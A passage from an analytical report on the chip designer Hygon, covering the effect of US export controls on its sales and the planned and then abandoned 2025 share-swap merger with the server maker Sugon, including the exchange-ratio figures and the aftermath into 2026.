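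The timing does not fit the strong version of the claim, however. Hygon's revenue more than doubled in 2022, although the restrictions on Nvidia arrived only in October of that year. In 2023, the first full year under them, growth dropped to 17%. The restrictions also directly affect only the DCU. Most Chinese companies can still buy ordinary server CPUs from Intel and AMD, so Hygon's CPU sales depend on customers who prefer a Chinese chip or have been told to buy one. China already wanted its own x86 processors before the restrictions, as the 2016 AMD deal shows. The controls made that policy more urgent and better funded, and they probably matter most for the DCU, whose sales Hygon does not report separately.

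The opposite claim is that export controls cap Hygon's growth, because factories that use American equipment need a licence to make its chips. The evidence for this is mostly indirect. Hygon reports rising material prices and tight packaging capacity, and it has paid suppliers billions of yuan in advance. In 2025 it sold the equivalent of 99% of its production, up from about 75% the year before, which suggests it had few finished chips to spare.

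Yet revenue has grown by more than half in each of the last two full years, and Cambricon, which is also on the Entity List, has grown even faster. If there is a cap, Hygon had not reached it by September 2026. A year's worth of inventory also seems inconsistent with a shortage, although part of it is unfinished chips, which would pile up if packaging were the bottleneck. So far the controls seem to have raised Hygon's costs more than they have reduced its sales, because it has to buy earlier, hold more stock and borrow to pay for it. They may also have limited its chips' performance, if they keep it from using the most advanced factories.

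Hygon's 2027 accounts should help show whether its sales are limited by manufacturing capacity or by a lack of customers. If capacity is the limit, the materials it has paid for should become sales as they arrive, whereas a lack of customers would make inventory grow faster than revenue and lead to write-downs.

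## The plan to absorb Sugon and why it was called off

For six months in 2025 Hygon planned to absorb Sugon, the server maker that owned 28% of it. In this absorption merger by share swap, Hygon would have issued new shares to Sugon's shareholders and taken over all of Sugon's assets, debts, contracts and staff, and Sugon would have left the stock exchange. Sugon was the larger business by revenue, with 13.1 billion yuan in 2024 to Hygon's 9.2 billion, and each made a profit of about 1.9 billion. But investors valued Hygon at 316 billion yuan and Sugon at only 91 billion, so Hygon had much more valuable shares to pay with.

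### The reasons for merging

The companies signed a letter of intent on Sunday, 25 May 2025, and trading in both stocks stopped the next morning. At that point Hygon said only that it wanted to seize new opportunities in information technology and strengthen its main business. Both boards approved a detailed plan on 6 June. The companies published it on 10 June, and trading resumed that day.

In the plan, Hygon argued that chip designers and server makers now have to develop their products together because AI servers pack processors ever more densely. It pointed to Nvidia, which had built a complete range of AI systems around its chips. Chinese suppliers were each strong in one area but did not combine into a competitive whole. Hygon would contribute processors, and Sugon would contribute servers, storage and data centres. The merged company would also spend less on duplicated work and management,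 and would be better protected against trade restrictions.

Government policy also favoured the deal. In April 2024 the State Council, China's cabinet, called for the stock market to play a bigger part in mergers, and the securities regulator followed with its own measures. According to Caixin's *Chinese Chipmaker Hygon to Buy Server Firm in $16 Billion Deal* (2025), the deal was the first absorption merger between listed companies announced under China's revised merger rules.

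The technical argument is reasonable, but Hygon gave no figure for the savings, and the two companies could already develop products together without merging. The plan is also hard to reconcile with Hygon's argument to the exchange in 2022 that control by Sugon could deter other server makers, because the merged company would have both supplied those server makers and competed with them. Hygon's list of risks for the merged company covered the economy, trade restrictions, integration and management, but not the loss of these customers.

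### How the companies set the exchange ratio

The companies based the share exchange ratio on average share prices over the 120 trading days before the announcement. Hygon's average was 143.46 yuan. Sugon's was 72.05 yuan, which they raised by 10% to 79.26 yuan. Dividing 79.26 by 143.46 gives 0.5525, the number of Hygon shares offered for each Sugon share. At 79.26 yuan a share, all of Sugon was worth 116 billion yuan.

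Caixin put the premium at 28% by comparing the 79.26 yuan set for each Sugon share with Sugon's last price before the halt, 61.90 yuan. But Sugon's shareholders would have received 0.5525 of a Hygon share for each of theirs, and Hygon had last traded at 136.13 yuan, below the 143.46 yuan used to set that ratio. At Hygon's last price, 0.5525 of a share was worth 75.21 yuan, a premium of 21.5%. Roughly half of this premium was the 10% that the companies had openly added. The rest came from using 120-day average prices, because Sugon's shares had fallen further below their average than Hygon's had.

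The ratio would have changed only for events such as dividends and bonus shares, or if regulators required it. Market moves, however large, would not have changed it.

Shareholders who opposed the merger could have taken cash instead, at the last closing prices before the halt, which were 61.90 yuan for a Sugon share and 136.13 yuan for a Hygon share. To qualify, they had to vote against every merger resolution, keep their shares until the payment date and file a claim in time. All other Sugon shareholders would have received Hygon shares, even if they had voted against the merger. Each board could reset its cash price once, but only after a lasting fall of more than 20% in both an index and the company's own shares, so in practice a reset would have lowered the price. The cash was unattractive to Sugon's shareholders from the start because it was worth 13 yuan a share less than the Hygon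 stock they were offered.

### What Hygon would have paid for Sugon's own business

Much of what Hygon planned to buy was its own stock, because Sugon held 649.9 million Hygon shares. Hygon would have cancelled those shares and issued 808.4 million new ones to Sugon's shareholders, a net increase of 158.5 million shares, or 6.8%.

At the last prices before the halt, Sugon was worth 90.6 billion yuan and its stake in Hygon 88.5 billion, which left only 2.1 billion for the rest of Sugon. The rest of Sugon had earned roughly 1.4 billion yuan in 2024, excluding its share of Hygon's profit, so investors were evidently discounting the Hygon stake rather than valuing the other businesses at so little. Such discounts are common when one listed company owns a large part of another, because the owner's shareholders cannot get at the stake directly. Sugon was also still bound by its 2018 promise not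 to sell about a third of the stake.

The merger would have removed that discount by giving Sugon's shareholders Hygon shares directly. Hygon would have paid for Sugon's other assets with the 158.5 million additional shares, worth 21.6 billion yuan at the last price. That was ten times the 2.1 billion yuan implied by the market but only about 16 times those assets' 2024 profit, while Hygon's own shares traded at 164 times profit. On these figures, including Sugon would have raised Hygon's 2024 earnings per share by about 60%.

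The dilution could have been much greater than 6.8%, however, because Hygon also planned to sell new shares to as many as 35 investors. It could sell up to 697 million, equal to 30% of its existing share count and more than four times the net increase from the swap. Hygon had not yet decided how much to raise, so its shareholders could not work out how much of the merged company they would own.

The merger would have made the three Chengdu city investors, which voted together, the largest shareholder, although Hygon calculated that their combined stake would fall from 17.00% to 15.91%. The Institute of Computing Technology, which controls Sugon, would have held 4.78% of Hygon through its asset management company. It had agreed to the merger even though it would lose its influence over a 28% block.

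### The approvals still needed

The agreement of 6 June would take effect only after a series of approvals. Both boards had to meet again once the valuation and combined accounts were ready, and then both companies' shareholders had to vote. Sugon would have had to abstain at Hygon's meeting because it was a party to the deal. The State Administration for Market Regulation had to clear the merger under competition law, the Shanghai exchange had to approve it, and the China Securities Regulatory Commission had to register it. The companies had met only one of the agreement's conditions, the institute's consent.

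Under the plan, creditors of either company could demand early repayment or guarantees, and Sugon had liabilities of 15.3 billion yuan. Sugon's business partners had to agree to the transfer of their contracts, and staff employed directly by Sugon had to sign new employment contracts with Hygon. Hygon would have gained 62% of Shuguang Shuchuang, a listed data-centre subsidiary of Sugon, so it would also have had to offer to buy out that company's other shareholders.

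When Hygon published the plan, it said it would call its shareholders' meeting later, but it never did. From July to November it issued six progress notices, about one a month.

### What the fixed ratio was worth by December

Hygon's shares closed at 219.30 yuan on 9 December, 61% above their price before the halt. The table's price for Sugon, about 97 yuan, is an estimate. It is based on a 10 December note on Hygon by He Lichao, an analyst at Capital Securities, which said that Sugon had long traded at a discount of about 20%. The estimate assumes this meant a discount to the value of the Hygon shares on offer.

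| | Before the halt | 9 December |
|---|---|---|
| Hygon share price (yuan) | 136.13 | 219.30 |
| Sugon share price (yuan) | 61.90 | about 97 |
| Value of 0.5525 Hygon shares (yuan) | 75.21 | 121.16 |
| Sugon's stake in Hygon (billion yuan) | 88.5 | 142.5 |
| Whole of Sugon (billion yuan) | 90.6 | about 142 |
| Net new Hygon shares (billion yuan) | 21.6 | 34.8 |

Sugon's shareholders stood to gain from the fixed ratio. For each Sugon share, they would have received Hygon stock worth 121 yuan, 46 yuan more than in May and about 24 yuan more than the market price of a Sugon share. Hygon's other shareholders would have paid 34.8 billion yuan in stock for a business that would have cost 21.6 billion on the same terms in May. The cash exit no longer protected them, since it offered 136 yuan for a Hygon share that sold for 219 in the market.

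But the ratio had not become much more generous relative to market prices. If the estimate for Sugon is right, its shares had risen almost as fast as Hygon's, and the premium had grown from 21.5% to about 25%. The true premium was probably larger, because Sugon's price partly reflected the chance of receiving Hygon shares and would probably have been lower without the merger plan.

### The companies' explanation

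Both boards voted to end the merger on 9 December, and the companies announced the decision the next day. Hygon said planning had taken so long because the deal was large and involved many parties. It said the market had changed considerably since the start and that conditions for the merger were not yet right. It also apologised to investors for the inconvenience and said it would ask shareholders to approve an interim dividend.

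Eight of Hygon's ten directors voted to end the merger. The other two, Li Jun and Sha Chaoqun, withdrew from the vote as related parties. Li was Sugon's legal representative, and Sha was Hygon's general manager. The companies did not need a shareholder vote to end the merger because it was still a preliminary plan, which shareholders had never approved.

Sha gave more detail at an investor briefing on 10 December. According to the financial news service 智通財經 (2025), Sha said that both companies' share prices had changed greatly since June and that the deal had failed because the parties' views differed. The published summary does not identify the parties or what they disagreed about. In June Hygon's main shareholders had all agreed to the merger in principle and promised not to sell until it was complete, so either someone changed their mind or the disagreement was about terms. Terms seem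 more likely, given how much Hygon's share price had changed.

### Other explanations

The date of the decision suggests a further reason, which Hygon did not mention in its notice. When a Chinese listed company buys assets with new shares, it generally has six months from the first board announcement to call a shareholders' meeting. If it misses the deadline, the board has to vote again and set the price from a new date. Hygon's six months ended on 10 December, the day after its board met. Continuing would probably have meant negotiating a new ratio, using share prices from months when the old ratio had already influenced Sugon's price. This would explain why the companies gave up when they did, but not why they had failed to agree by then.

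He Lichao argued that the merger's failure had an advantage for Hygon, because Sugon's servers earn low margins and would have lowered the valuation investors gave Hygon. This is the best case against the merger from the point of view of Hygon's shareholders. Higher earnings per share would have done them little good if investors had started to value the whole company as a server maker. He Lichao kept a "buy" rating on the stock.

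The United States had also recently approved sales to China of the H200, a powerful Nvidia AI chip. Sha expected the chip to increase competition but thought the required revenue-sharing would make it expensive for Chinese buyers, according to TrendForce's *China’s US$16.4B Chip Megamerger Collapses* (2025). The approval came too late to explain why six months had passed without a shareholders' meeting.

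Suspicious trading can also stop a Chinese merger, and Hygon had listed it among the risks. China Post Securities, Sugon's adviser, checked trading by insiders and their close relatives from 10 June to 9 December and found that no individual on its list had traded either stock. CITIC Securities, Hygon's adviser, had bought 22 million Sugon shares on its own account and sold almost as many. CITIC said this was normal business, kept separate from its advisory work by internal barriers. China Post, relying partly on CITIC's own report, concluded that the trades were unrelated to the merger. Nothing in the check suggests that insider trading ended the deal.

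### Other failed chip mergers in 2025

Chinese companies had announced 122 semiconductor mergers and acquisitions in 2025 by late December and had terminated 11 of them, or 9%, according to data from the research firm IT Juzi in Caixin's *China’s Semiconductor M&A Spree Hits Snag on Valuation Clashes* (2025). The final failure rate may well be higher, since some of the other deals were probably still awaiting approval. Goke Microelectronics dropped its purchase of a radio filter maker in late November, and 3Peak, VeriSilicon and Dioo each abandoned an acquisition in December.

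Caixin attributes the failures mainly to price. Listed buyers wanted private companies cheaply, while owners of good technology held out for more. They had reason to, because investors were paying very high prices for shares in new chip companies. On 24 December, shares in Moore Threads, a newly listed designer of graphics processors, closed 455% above their offering price.

Hygon's deal only partly fits this pattern. Price may well have been the problem, but Sugon was already listed, so it could not wait for a better price in an IPO. Its market value was also public every day, which should have made agreement easier. It was harder to determine how much of that value came from its Hygon shares, a difficulty that presumably few of the other deals had.

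### The two companies since the merger failed

KrASIA's *Hygon scraps merger plan with Sugon* (2025) reported that shares in both companies fell after the announcement. Hygon's shares had recovered by the start of 2026. Sugon's market value was 127.5 billion yuan on 24 December, according to Caixin, about a tenth below the estimate for 9 December but still 41% higher than before the halt. If Hygon's share price was above 196 yuan, Sugon's stake in Hygon alone was worth more than Sugon's entire market value on that date. The discount that the merger would have removed had therefore probably grown.

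The companies said they would keep working together. Hygon planned to continue developing hardware and software with Sugon and other partners, and Sha said the two could coordinate everything from chip design to computing services as independent companies, TrendForce reported. If so, the merger was less necessary than Hygon had claimed in June, when it called integration an urgent need for the Chinese industry.

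Hygon had promised not to plan another major restructuring for at least a month, a period that ended on 10 January 2026. Sugon's actions since then suggest that it expects to stay independent. In February Sugon set out plans to issue convertible bonds, which holders can exchange for shares, and in August it listed 8 billion yuan of them. The bonds would complicate a new merger, because the companies would also have to settle what happened to the bondholders. Later in August Sugon published its half-year results in China Securities Journal as a separate listed company.

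Li Jun now chairs both Hygon and Sugon, so a revived merger remains possible, but the old share-exchange ratio would be a poor starting point. In the first half of 2026, Sugon's revenue grew 28% to 7.5 billion yuan, while Hygon's grew about 66% to 9.1 billion. Hygon is now the larger company by sales as well as by market value.
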